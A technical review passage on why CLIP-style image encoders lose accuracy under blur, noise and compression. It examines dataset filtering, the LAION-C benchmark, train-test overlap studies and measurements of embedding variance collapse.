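A CLIP-score filter could plausibly remove noisy or blurred pictures, because corruption changes the image embedding and often makes it less similar to the text. If a sharp photograph of a dog scores 0.33 with its caption and a badly blurred copy scores 0.28, LAION's threshold keeps the first and discards the second. Such a filter would favour pictures that the filtering model already recognises easily, so encoders trained on the filtered data would see fewer of the pictures that model finds difficult.

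How often this happens is unknown. None of the papers on LAION, CommonPool, MetaCLIP or DFN reports the share of noisy, blurred or heavily compressed images before and after selection. *Who's in and who's out?* makes the related criticism that "alignment" between image and text is poorly defined and not clearly connected to quality. Researchers could test this directly with little compute by adding noise or blur to a sample of CommonPool images, rescoring the pairs, and counting how many fall out of the top 30%. Lin and colleagues have already run a detector for printed words over LAION's images, and sharpness or compression could be estimated in the same way.

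The other cleaning rules have little to do with image quality. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists "very small or corrupted images" among the things that typical pipelines drop, but "corrupted" probably means damaged files. LAION's 5 KB minimum file size could remove some heavily compressed or blurred images, because compression and blur shrink a file, whereas noise usually enlarges it. The minimum still left many small images in LAION-400M, where about 145 million of the 413 million images are under 256 pixels on both sides.

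MetaCLIP's selection algorithm never uses the image, so it cannot reject a picture for being blurred. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) criticises this kind of curation for ignoring the distribution of visual content, though the criticism is about the balance of subjects, not image quality. In other steps of the MetaCLIP pipeline, Xu and colleagues removed near-duplicate images, which may include copies of one photograph saved at different levels of compression, and blurred faces before training.

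MetaCLIP does worse than DFN-2B on ImageNet-C at every severity, even though DFN-2B's filter scores the picture together with the text and so could remove degraded pictures. This suggests that losing such pictures is not the main influence on robustness. In Zimmerli and colleagues' tests with circular masks, DFN-2B loses a smaller share of its correct predictions than MetaCLIP-400M under the faintest masks (15.0% compared with 23.2%) but a larger share under the most opaque (87.7% compared with 83.0%). They suggest that the filter may have excluded pictures of partly hidden objects, but they did not check the dataset, and no such reversal appears on ImageNet-C.

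Only the ConvNeXt pair fits the concern that curation reduces exposure to blurred and noisy images. LAION-Aesthetic keeps images with high scores for visual appeal, and blurred or noisy photographs would often score low. Training on it instead of LAION-2B raised average classification accuracy by 1 point and lowered accuracy on 3D corruptions by 2 points. This is a small difference from a single pair of encoders, and selecting for visual appeal also changes which subjects and styles remain in the data.

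## Tests of whether web training data already contains the corruptions

Photographs on the web are often blurred, grainy or heavily compressed, so a CLIP-style encoder may have trained on pictures much like those in ImageNet-C. A good score on that benchmark would then partly reflect exposure to similar images during training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that web datasets already contain ImageNet-C's corruptions, while Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training data lacked them. Neither group counted the corrupted pictures in a training set. The training experiments that come closest to an answer removed sketches and paintings from the data, but not noisy or blurred pictures.

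### The argument behind LAION-C

ImageNet-C was meant to test models on corruptions absent from ImageNet's training photographs, so a model that did well had handled something new. Li and colleagues point out that LAION's hundreds of millions of web images include blurred and noisy ones, and they think a model trained on LAION has probably seen every realistic corruption. Such models might therefore do well on older benchmarks because the test images differ less from their training images.

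Exposure to the corruptions during training would explain high scores, but zero-shot CLIP scores lower on ImageNet-C than supervised models with the same architecture. Exposure could still explain part of the 12 to 15 points of effective robustness that CLIP's transformers have on that benchmark.

To test models on distortions that are rare even on the web, Li and colleagues built the LAION-C benchmark from 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs in 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and tool. Each photograph appears under each of six artificial distortions at five intensities, which makes 131,040 images. The table describes the distortions and gives average accuracy over the five intensities for people and for a large Vision Transformer (ViT-H) that began as a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B. The last column gives the same model's accuracy after further training on the distortions.

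| Distortion | What the algorithm does | Average person | Best person | ViT-H | ViT-H, trained on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short line segments | 43.6% | 55.3% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 71.0% | 78.7% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
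| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 53.1% | 63.4% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Adds 150 to 1,000 overlapping shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches of other pictures | 29.1% | 35.7% | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Average | | 47.0% | 55.2% | 57.3% | 87.7% |

The human scores come from 19 people who completed 11,400 trials in a darkened cabin. Each picture stayed on screen for 2.5 seconds, compared with 200 milliseconds in Geirhos and colleagues' work, and the person then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the best human score of 55.2% is the average of the best result on each distortion rather than one person's score.

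The ViT-H scores about 25 points higher than the best person on the luminance checkerboard and on geometric shapes, but lower on mosaics, glitches and stickers. Li and colleagues suspect that models use bits of background that people ignore. Even at the lowest intensity, the shapes cover 62% of the object on average and the stickers cover 66%.

### Three comparisons between LAION and the two benchmarks

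Li and colleagues first searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words. They easily found similar-looking images for all four families (noise, blur, weather and digital changes). The search shows that such images exist in LAION but gives little indication of how common they are. If only one image in 100,000 had motion blur, a collection of 400 million would still contain 4,000 such images. Searching by name may also favour pictures whose text mentions the effect, such as an illustration of television static, over ordinary photographs that happen to be grainy.

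Li and colleagues then compared the difficulty of the two benchmarks, using a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories. Models' scores levelled off on ImageNet-C but varied widely, and were often much lower, on LAION-C. They reason that when a model solves a test almost perfectly, either it generalises very well or the test is not really new to it. Their comparison can't separate these two possibilities. A low score on LAION-C may also have causes other than unfamiliarity. The strongest intensities were set so that either people or a ViT-B would do no better than chance, and people find the benchmark hard even though they never trained on LAION. An object that is nine tenths hidden would be hard to recognise even for a model trained on many such pictures.

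The third comparison uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how far apart two collections of images are. An encoder turns every image into a list of features. If the features of the two collections have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

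The first term measures the distance between the average images, and the second measures the difference in how the images vary. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C, with a CLIP-trained ViT-B as the encoder.

This is the best of the three comparisons because it does not depend on hand-picked examples or on classification accuracy. But it lacks a baseline, the distance from LAION to ImageNet's clean photographs, so we can't tell how much of the distance of 40 comes from the corruptions. If the baseline were 35, they would add almost nothing. LAION-C's 16 categories also cover less than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which could make it more distant from LAION even without distortions. And the distance grows with the strength of a distortion as well as its rarity, since covering most of a picture changes its features a lot.

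Together, the comparisons are good evidence that LAION-C is less like LAION than ImageNet-C is. But for the exposure account to hold, LAION must also contain enough noisy and blurred pictures to change how accurately a model classifies similar ones.

### Scores on LAION-C

Comparing scores on ImageNet-C and LAION-C tests this indirectly. If web-trained models do better on ImageNet-C because they saw similar corruptions in training, their advantage should be smaller on LAION-C, whose distortions they did not see. All the models below, including those that began as CLIP, finished their training on labelled ImageNet images, so their scores do not measure zero-shot robustness. This final training may have reduced or increased their resistance to distortions.

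| Model | Pretraining | Clean | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | Predicting hidden parts of 30 million images | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, OpenAI's data | 88.3% | 57.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | CLIP, LAION-2B | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| ViT-B/16 with AugReg | ImageNet-21K labels | 85.5% | 47.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP, LAION-2B | 87.6% | 42.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, LAION-2B | 85.4% | 36.4% |
| ResNet-50 | None (ImageNet labels only) | 81.2% | 19.9% |

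The large CLIP-pretrained models are far ahead of the ResNet-50, but they are also much larger. Among the three base-sized models, the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K labels does best, leading the LAION-trained ConvNeXt by 4.8 points even though the ConvNeXt is 2.1 points more accurate on clean images. Hwang and colleagues found a similar order on ImageNet-C itself, where an AugReg model led a LAION-trained ViT-B/16 by 3.5 points after both had trained on ImageNet labels. LAION pretraining therefore trails heavy augmentation by roughly similar margins on both benchmarks. This gives little sign that LAION pretraining has a special benefit on ImageNet-C, though the models differ too much in architecture and input size to rule one out.

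The two benchmarks also rank models similarly. Among 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) is 0.66, which means that, ignoring ties, the same model scores higher on both benchmarks in 83% of pairs. The rankings would probably agree less if ImageNet-C mainly measured familiarity with web images.

The last column of the first table is the strongest evidence that training on distorted images can improve accuracy on them. Li and colleagues trained the ViT-H on more than 336,000 distorted ImageNet photographs to show that such images still contain enough information to be classified, and its average accuracy rose by 30 points. However, those photographs had correct labels and the exact distortions used in the test, whereas a blurred photograph on the web comes with a caption that may barely describe it.

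### An overlap test on Flickr images

Wang and colleagues based their opposite view on CLIP's poor results on synthetic shifts. They also suspected that CLIP's training data overlapped with the natural-shift test sets, whose pictures came from the web. This overlap is easier to check, but OpenAI never released the training data, so they used YFCC100M, a large Flickr collection that they treated as part of it.

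Wang and colleagues embedded test images and YFCC100M images with CLIP's ResNet50x16 encoder and computed the cosine similarity between them. They removed test images whose similarity exceeded a threshold and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy fell on ImageNet-V2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet. The researchers concluded that overlap accounts for at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. They also searched Google Images for ImageNet-V2 pictures and found very similar or identical copies.

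The drop on ImageNet-V2 has other possible causes. For example, test images with close matches on Flickr may be more typical pictures of their class. Removing them would then leave a harder set, and accuracy would fall even for a model that had never trained on the matches. ImageNet-V2's images come from Flickr, so it is the set most likely to overlap with a Flickr collection. Overlap there does not explain CLIP's much larger gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

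For corruptions, the test has a more basic limitation because it looks for copies of particular images, while the exposure account is about types of corruption. A training set could contain millions of blurred photographs but no close match for a given blurred teapot from ImageNet-C. The test may also miss matches for corrupted images because its detector is a CLIP encoder, whose embeddings change when an image is distorted. The rise in accuracy on Stylized ImageNet therefore does not show that corrupted images were missing from the training data.

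### Retraining CLIP without the most similar images

A better way to measure the effect of overlap is to remove images from the training set and retrain. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates. They noted that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy also rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches whose closest LAION image was fairly dissimilar to as much as 69% on sketches with a copy in LAION.

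Their method gives LAION the same distance from a test set as ImageNet has. Let $s(t,x)$ be the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of test image t and training image x. For each test image, the closest match in ImageNet's training set sets a limit:

$$s^*(t) = \max_{x\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,x)$$

They then delete every LAION image x with $s(t,x) > s^*(t)$ for any test image t. If the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6, for example, a LAION sketch of a violin with a similarity of 0.8 has to go, while a LAION sketch of a cat with a similarity of 0.4 stays. Mayilvahanan and colleagues added ImageNet's training images to the data, with simple captions, and trained a new ViT-B/32 on each version:

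| Images removed for similarity to | Number removed | Clean | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test set | 0 | 68.7% | 59.7% | 72.9% | 50.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.3 million | 68.8% | 59.8% | 72.6% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 59.6% | 69.5% | 46.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 59.5% | 69.4% | 44.8% |
| Any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 58.6% | 67.9% | 44.1% |

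The model kept most of its accuracy. It still scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch after the 8.3 million images closest to that set were removed, whereas the trend for ImageNet models predicts about 14% at the same clean accuracy. Removing the images closest to ImageNet-V2 did not change accuracy on ImageNet-V2. These results count against Wang and colleagues' interpretation of their own test, at least for LAION-trained models.

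Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not apply the method to ImageNet-C. They also recognised that it leaves much relevant material in the data. Removing the closest sketches of dogs, for example, still left sketches of other animals, and a model might combine what it learned from sketches of cats with what it learned from photographs of dogs.

### Removing a whole style

Their next study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), tested that possibility. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the rest of LAION-200M. Between 8% and 14% of the collection were renditions, compared with about 1% or less of ImageNet's training set. At least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier study's largest removal were also renditions.

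They kept only images that the classifiers labeled with high confidence, which gave them 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition). They trained a ViT-B/32 on LAION-Natural and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because some contained images of the wrong kind.

| Training set (57 million images) | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
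|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not reduce accuracy on natural images. The ratio was stable for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs alone did not close the gap. However, models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

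Together, the two studies show that CLIP depends on having trained on images in the same style as the test images, but not heavily on near-copies of them. This makes the exposure account plausible for corruptions, because blurred photographs of other objects could help in the same way as sketches of other objects. It also makes CLIP's ImageNet-C results more puzzling. Renditions make up at most about a seventh of LAION, yet training on them more than doubles CLIP's accuracy on renditions. If blurred and noisy photographs were as common and as useful, one would expect CLIP to have an obvious advantage on corruptions too.

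LAION-Natural can't show whether web training data already contains the corruptions, because its definition of "natural" depends on texture. Under the labelling rules, a blurry, grainy or low-resolution photograph is natural if its texture is still visible, but belongs in one of the other groups if much of the texture is lost. LAION-Natural therefore keeps mildly degraded photographs and excludes many badly degraded ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expected their method to work for other kinds of image if someone can label a small set of examples consistently.

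### The problem of JPEG compression

CLIP trails its supervised counterparts by 18 to 21 points under JPEG compression, one of its largest deficits on ImageNet-C, even though JPEG is one of the web's most common image formats and so should be the most common corruption in CLIP's training data. *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression* (2023) also reports that precision falls as compression increases for every image encoder released with CLIP. That decline alone does not show that CLIP is unusually sensitive, because the paper used CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, and strong compression destroys much of the object at that size.

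A defender of the exposure account can reply that ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files too, so supervised models have had similar exposure. ImageNet-C also compresses images much more heavily than usual, with quality settings from 25 down to 7 on a scale that goes up to 100. And it compresses each picture after shrinking it to the model's input size, whereas CLIP's training shrinks web pictures that are already compressed. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which hides many compression marks and much of the noise, so many web pictures that look degraded at full size may look fairly clean by the time they reach the encoder.

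These replies explain why training on corrupted web images might not help, but they also weaken the original claim that ImageNet-C is no longer out of distribution for web-trained models. If few training images have strong compression or noise at the encoder's input size, the benchmark's corruptions are still largely out of distribution.

Exposure to a corruption during training may also fail to make an encoder robust to it. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested how well the embeddings of 47 image encoders show how a picture was processed. They saved ImageNet photographs with six JPEG settings, at quality levels from 75 to 95, and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the embedding. Guessing would give 17% accuracy, but the classifier exceeded 80% with some CLIP-style encoders, although people can barely see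 the differences. Accuracy was generally lowest with encoders that learn from images alone.

Ramos and colleagues then tested whether this information interferes with object recognition. They classified each test image by the labels of its nearest neighbours among the training images. When all the training images shared one JPEG setting and the test image had another, accuracy was only slightly lower than with matching settings. But accuracy dropped sharply for some encoders when only the training images from the wrong classes shared the test image's setting. CLIP-style encoders were the most affected, because they produced more similar representations for images with the same compression.

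CLIP's training objective is a likely reason. Most web pictures appear at only one level of compression, so matching pictures to captions does not directly require sharp and compressed copies of the same photograph to have similar embeddings. If compression is related to content, for instance because one shopping site heavily compresses all its product photographs, encoding the compression level can even help the model match pictures to captions.

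To test the role of augmentation, Ramos and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ViT-B/32 encoder on 15 million Flickr images, with and without random colour changes, greyscale and blur. Training on the altered images made the encoder retain much less information about how an image had been processed, including its JPEG settings, and made its object recognition less dependent on those settings. This benefit extended to JPEG compression even though it was not one of the alterations. Augmentation is not the whole explanation, because SigLIP retains relatively little information about JPEG settings even though it was trained without heavy augmentation.

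*Uniformity First* (2025) tested a LAION-trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C with prompts that described the corruption, but the prompts did not recover the lost accuracy. The paper concludes that CLIP cannot adequately represent concepts of image quality. Ramos and colleagues' results suggest a narrower explanation, in which the image embedding contains information about quality but the text encoder has not learned to match it, perhaps because captions rarely mention compression or noise.

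Some of CLIP's weakness on noisy images may come from preprocessing rather than training data. Before an image enters a network, software subtracts a fixed mean from the pixel values and divides by a fixed standard deviation. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) concludes that CLIP's Vision Transformers are sensitive to Gaussian noise because of the constants OpenAI chose for this step. Replacing them with those of Inception, an older family of networks, made the CLIP models more robust, and other Vision Transformers became more sensitive when given constants like OpenAI's. Poor results on noise are therefore weak evidence that the training data lacked noisy images.

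### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could adapt the style experiment to corruptions. They could label several thousand LAION images for noise, blur and compression, viewing them at the encoder's input size, and train a classifier to find images that are almost certainly undamaged. This step alone would supply the missing count of corrupted images. Researchers could then train one ViT-B/32 on the undamaged images and another on an equally large random sample, and compare their zero-shot accuracy on each ImageNet-C corruption. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models of this size in several days on a single machine with four or eight processors.

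If exposure to corruptions during training matters, the model trained on undamaged images should do worse than the other model on ImageNet-C but about as well on LAION-C, whose distortions are rare in both training sets. If the models differ on both benchmarks, the cause is probably some other property of the removed images. For example, blurred photographs may show different subjects from sharp ones, so the two training sets should have similar captions.

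Adding corruptions artificially would give a cleaner comparison, because the subjects would stay exactly the same. Researchers could take the undamaged set, blur a random 10% of the pictures, and keep them blurred throughout training. In a second run, they could blur each picture a random 10% of the times the model processes it. Both models would train on the same number of blurred images, but only the second would see sharp and blurred versions of the same picture with the same caption. If both improved equally on blurred test images, exposure to blurred images would be enough to produce the gain. If only the second improved, blurred photographs on the web would do little for CLIP, however common they are.

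## Measurements of what corruptions do inside the encoder

Corruptions make CLIP's embeddings of different images more alike, which makes the classes harder to tell apart. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have little or no such effect, even though CLIP makes many errors on ImageNet-A. This difference may help explain why robustness to natural shifts does not guarantee robustness to corruptions. The measurements cover only CLIP-style encoders, so we can't tell from them whether the effect is smaller in supervised models.

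### Fixed text embeddings and moving image embeddings

Noise or blur moves only the image embedding v, while the class embeddings stay fixed. If all embeddings have length 1, the choice between classes a and b depends on the sign of

$$v\cdot t_a - v\cdot t_b = v\cdot(t_a-t_b)$$

where $t_a$ and $t_b$ are the class embeddings. Movement at right angles to $t_a-t_b$ does not change the sign, however far the image embedding travels. An error occurs when movement along $t_a-t_b$ outweighs the original margin. For the dog photograph described earlier, with similarities of 0.29 for "golden retriever" and 0.26 for "Labrador retriever", a change of just over 0.03 in the difference is enough.

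A corruption could cause such errors by pushing all images towards the same few class embeddings, or by erasing the differences between images of different classes. Most of the measurements concern the second possibility.

### Variance collapse

Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, split the spread of image embeddings into variance between classes and variance within them. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of image i, $\bar z_c$ the mean embedding of the $N_c$ images in class c, and $\bar z$ the mean of all images. With C classes,

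$$V_{\text{between}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lVert\bar z_c-\bar z\rVert^2,\qquad V_{\text{within}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert z_i-\bar z_c\rVert^2$$

The first is large when the class means are far apart, and the second is small when images of the same class have similar embeddings. Both conditions make classification easier.

The main test used CIFAR-100-C, which applies ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to small images from 100 classes. Bao and colleagues ran a CLIP ViT-B/16 on the clean images and on every corruption at five severities, for a total of 76 settings. In each setting, they calculated both variances from the true labels and measured zero-shot accuracy. Both variances fell as severity rose for every type of corruption, a pattern they call variance collapse. The table gives the correlation of each variance with accuracy, including results for two other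 encoders and datasets.

| Encoder and test set | Between classes | Within classes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100-C | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

An invented two-dimensional example shows how the variances relate to errors. The class embeddings are (0.6, 0.8) for "cat" and (−0.6, 0.8) for "dog", so the model predicts "cat" whenever an image's first coordinate is positive. Two clean cat pictures have embeddings at (0.80, 0.60) and (0.28, 0.96), and two clean dog pictures at (−0.80, 0.60) and (−0.28, 0.96). The class means are (0.54, 0.78) and (−0.54, 0.78), and the overall mean is (0, 0.78), so the variance between classes is 0.54², or 0.292. Each picture differs from its class mean by 0.26 in the first coordinate and 0.18 in the second, so the variance within classes is 0.26² + 0.18²,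 or 0.100.

Now suppose two different corruptions move the embeddings. The dogs always mirror the cats, and all embeddings keep length 1.

| Condition | First coordinates of the cats | Variance between classes | Variance within classes | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 and 0.28 | 0.292 | 0.100 | 4 of 4 |
| Corruption A | 0.40 and 0.14 | 0.073 | 0.018 | 4 of 4 |
| Corruption B | 0.28 and −0.10 | 0.008 | 0.036 | 2 of 4 |

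Corruption A draws all the embeddings towards the point (0, 1) and cuts both variances by at least three quarters, but every prediction stays correct. Corruption B also lowers both variances, and it moves one cat and one dog to the wrong side of the decision boundary. Low variance therefore does not hurt accuracy as long as the class means stay far apart relative to the spread within each class.

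Bao and colleagues use a mathematical model with two classes to explain why both variances fall. Each image's features have four parts: a class signal, μ or −μ; $d_{\text{irr}}$ features unrelated to the class, such as background; a shift sδ that is the same for every image; and $d_{\text{noise}}$ features of random noise. Here s is the severity, which scales both the shift and the noise. The encoder then rescales the features to length 1. For a large sample,

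$$V_{\text{between}}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{D},\quad V_{\text{within}}=\frac{d_{\text{irr}}+s^2d_{\text{noise}}}{D},\quad D=\lVert\mu\rVert^2+d_{\text{irr}}+s^2\left(\lVert\delta\rVert^2+d_{\text{noise}}\right)$$

As severity rises, D grows and the variance between classes falls. The variance within classes falls only if the shared shift is large enough relative to the noise. Because it fell in the experiments, Bao and colleagues infer that the encoder represents the corruption itself, which leaves less room for the features that identify the object.

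Dividing the first formula by the second gives $\lVert\mu\rVert^2/(d_{\text{irr}}+s^2d_{\text{noise}})$, which does not depend on δ. In this model, the shared shift shrinks both variances by the same factor, much as corruption A does, and only the random noise makes the classes overlap more. The shared shift can still cause errors if it moves images closer to one class embedding than to another.

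### Does lost separation cause the errors?

More severe corruption lowers both variance and accuracy, so the two would correlate even if neither influenced the other. The correlation of 0.98 therefore does not show that variance collapse causes the errors. Lower variance within classes, for example, goes with lower accuracy in these data, even though a smaller spread within classes should help a classifier.

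Bao and colleagues also tested an intervention, Mint, which adjusts the encoder's normalisation layers during testing to increase the variance between classes. Mint has no access to the true labels, so it groups images by the encoder's predictions. The variance between the true classes also rose, and accuracy at the highest severity rose from 35.8% to 44.1% on CIFAR-100-C and from 39.6% to 47.0% on ImageNet-C.

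This is stronger evidence of a causal link than the correlation, but Mint changes several things at once. It moves each class embedding towards the average embedding of the images assigned to that class, and it uses seven prompts per class, which alone raise accuracy on ImageNet-C to 41.6%. The benefit is also not specific to corruptions, since accuracy rose from 73.0% to 75.6% on clean ImageNet, from 68.4% to 74.1% on clean CIFAR-100 and, with a ViT-B/16, from 72.7% to 78.1% on ImageNet-R.

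*BATCLIP* (Maharana, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a more specific test. It also adjusts normalisation layers during testing, in both the image and text encoders, and tries each of its training objectives separately. One objective brings the mean embedding of each predicted class closer to its text embedding, and another pushes the class means apart. The table gives the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 at severity 5.

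| Objective | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 61.2% | 35.8% | 24.5% |
| Bring class means closer to the text embeddings | 61.2% | 36.6% | 22.8% |
| Push class means apart | 73.2% | 41.4% | 30.1% |

Separating the classes helped on all three datasets, while aligning images more closely with the text barely helped or did harm. This suggests that the main problem with corrupted images is poor separation between classes rather than excessive distance from the text embeddings. However, both objectives rely on the model's own error-prone predictions, and errors may do more damage when they pull images towards the wrong text.

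### Crowding under natural shifts and under corruptions

*Uniformity First* contains the most direct internal comparison of the two kinds of shift. The researchers tested a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B on ImageNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and the highest severity of ImageNet-C. Besides accuracy, they measured:

- the entropy of the predictions, $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class c, so that a low value means a confident prediction
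- the uniformity loss, the average of $\exp(-\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert^2)$ over pairs of images, which equals 1 if all images have the same embedding and is lower the more the embeddings spread out
- the gap between image and text embeddings, measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average movement needed to turn one set of points into the other

| Test set | Accuracy | Entropy | Uniformity loss | Image-text gap |
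|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.0% | 0.75 | 0.513 | 1.291 |
| ImageNet-A | 32.9% | 1.22 | 0.538 | 1.333 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.4% | 0.60 | 0.500 | 1.348 |
| ImageNet-C, average | 23.1% | 2.40 | 0.715 | 1.311 |
| Brightness only | 54.8% | 1.06 | 0.601 | 1.293 |
| JPEG compression only | 36.8% | 1.63 | 0.630 | 1.293 |
| Gaussian noise only | 6.0% | 3.77 | 0.855 | 1.299 |

If all pairs of images were equally far apart, the uniformity loss on clean ImageNet would correspond to a cosine similarity of about 0.67 between any two images. The average loss on ImageNet-C would correspond to 0.83, and the loss for Gaussian noise to 0.92. The corruptions must cause these increases, since ImageNet-C uses the same photographs as the ImageNet validation set.

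Low accuracy alone does not explain the crowding. The encoder is slightly less accurate on ImageNet-A than on JPEG-compressed images, yet its embeddings of ImageNet-A are almost as spread out as those of ordinary photographs. It still gives different ImageNet-A pictures clearly different embeddings but often matches them with the wrong class. Brightness changes cause more crowding than ImageNet-A does, although the encoder is 22 points more accurate on them. Embeddings of renditions are slightly more spread out than those of ImageNet photographs.

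The gap between image and text embeddings, by contrast, is larger for both natural shifts than for the average corruption. Gaussian noise causes the most errors but hardly changes the gap. This agrees with the results of Maharana and colleagues' two objectives. The comparison is limited because ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R cover only 200 classes and contain different pictures from ImageNet. Fewer classes can lower the entropy and alter the image-text gap, but would not obviously make the image embeddings more spread out.

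The uniformity loss measures nearly the same thing as the total variance in Bao and colleagues' work, because the average squared distance between two randomly chosen embeddings is twice their total variance. The two groups therefore found much the same crowding in encoders with different training data. But the uniformity loss does not use class labels, so it cannot distinguish harmless shrinkage, as in corruption A, from overlap between classes.

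None of these measurements includes a supervised model. Researchers could use the matched pairs in the RoZ benchmark to compare how much each encoder's ratio of between-class to within-class variance falls under each corruption. If the ratio fell further for CLIP than for its supervised counterpart on JPEG compression and pixelation but not on fog, that would help explain why CLIP's deficits differ so much between corruptions.

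### Prompts that name the corruption

Describing the corruption in the prompt did not raise average accuracy, which suggests that a poor match between the prompt and the picture's condition is not the problem. *Uniformity First* tested prompts of the form "a photo of a [class name] corrupted by [corruption name]", with ten synonyms for each corruption. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 23.1% to 22.7%, and no corruption type gained more than 0.6 points. The usual set of 80 general prompts did slightly better, at 24.0%. Maharana and colleagues also found no drastic change when they tried different prompts, and Wang and colleagues' learned prompts made little difference.

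When the encoder classified images by corruption type instead of object class, it was right 23.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing among the 15 types. It correctly identified fog in 79% of cases, motion blur in 76% and defocus blur in 69%, but JPEG compression in only 1%. Some of the errors are understandable, since the three types of noise look much alike.

But naming the corruption in the prompt reduced object accuracy even for fog, motion blur and defocus blur. A likely reason is that every prompt contains the same phrase. If the phrase moves all the class embeddings in roughly the same direction, every similarity changes by about the same amount and the ranking of the classes stays the same. Even a correct description of the corruption may not restore the differences between a blurred cat and a blurred dog.

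### Accuracy by severity and the information that remains

Maharana and colleagues plotted zero-shot accuracy against corruption severity for a ResNet-101 and three Vision Transformers, and most corruptions caused a noticeable drop even at severity 1, the mildest level. By severity 5, the ViT-B/16's accuracy had fallen from 67.7% to 24.5% on ImageNet, from 66.6% to 35.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 90.1% to 61.2% on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-101 scored only 10.8% on CIFAR-100 with the strongest Gaussian noise. The paper gives its clean accuracy as 49% in one place and 46.1% in another.

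*Uniformity First* reports the full progression for its LAION-trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C. The last column gives accuracy after adapting the encoder to unlabelled test images with UnInfo, the paper's method, which spreads the embeddings out and makes the predictions more confident.

| Severity | Zero-shot accuracy | Odds of a correct answer divided by | Accuracy after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
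| 0 (clean) | 67.0% | 1.0 | 67.8% |
| 1 | 56.1% | 1.6 | 58.8% |
| 2 | 48.5% | 2.1 | 52.1% |
| 3 | 42.1% | 2.8 | 46.6% |
| 4 | 32.9% | 4.1 | 37.8% |
| 5 | 23.1% | 6.8 | 27.1% |

The largest single drop in percentage points, 10.9, comes between the clean images and severity 1, so the encoder does not fail only on badly damaged images.

The adapted encoder received no labels, so the accuracy it regained must come from object information that survived the corruption. The gain is modest. At severity 5, Mint did better than UnInfo on this encoder and reached 29.1%, recovering 6 of the 44 points lost. Spreading the embeddings out also helps less on its own than the link between crowding and errors might suggest. When UnInfo did not adjust the balance between its objectives, adding the uniformity objective raised accuracy from 25.5% to 26.1%. Adjusting the balance during testing raised it to 27.1%,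 and the researchers credit their results to a combination of components.

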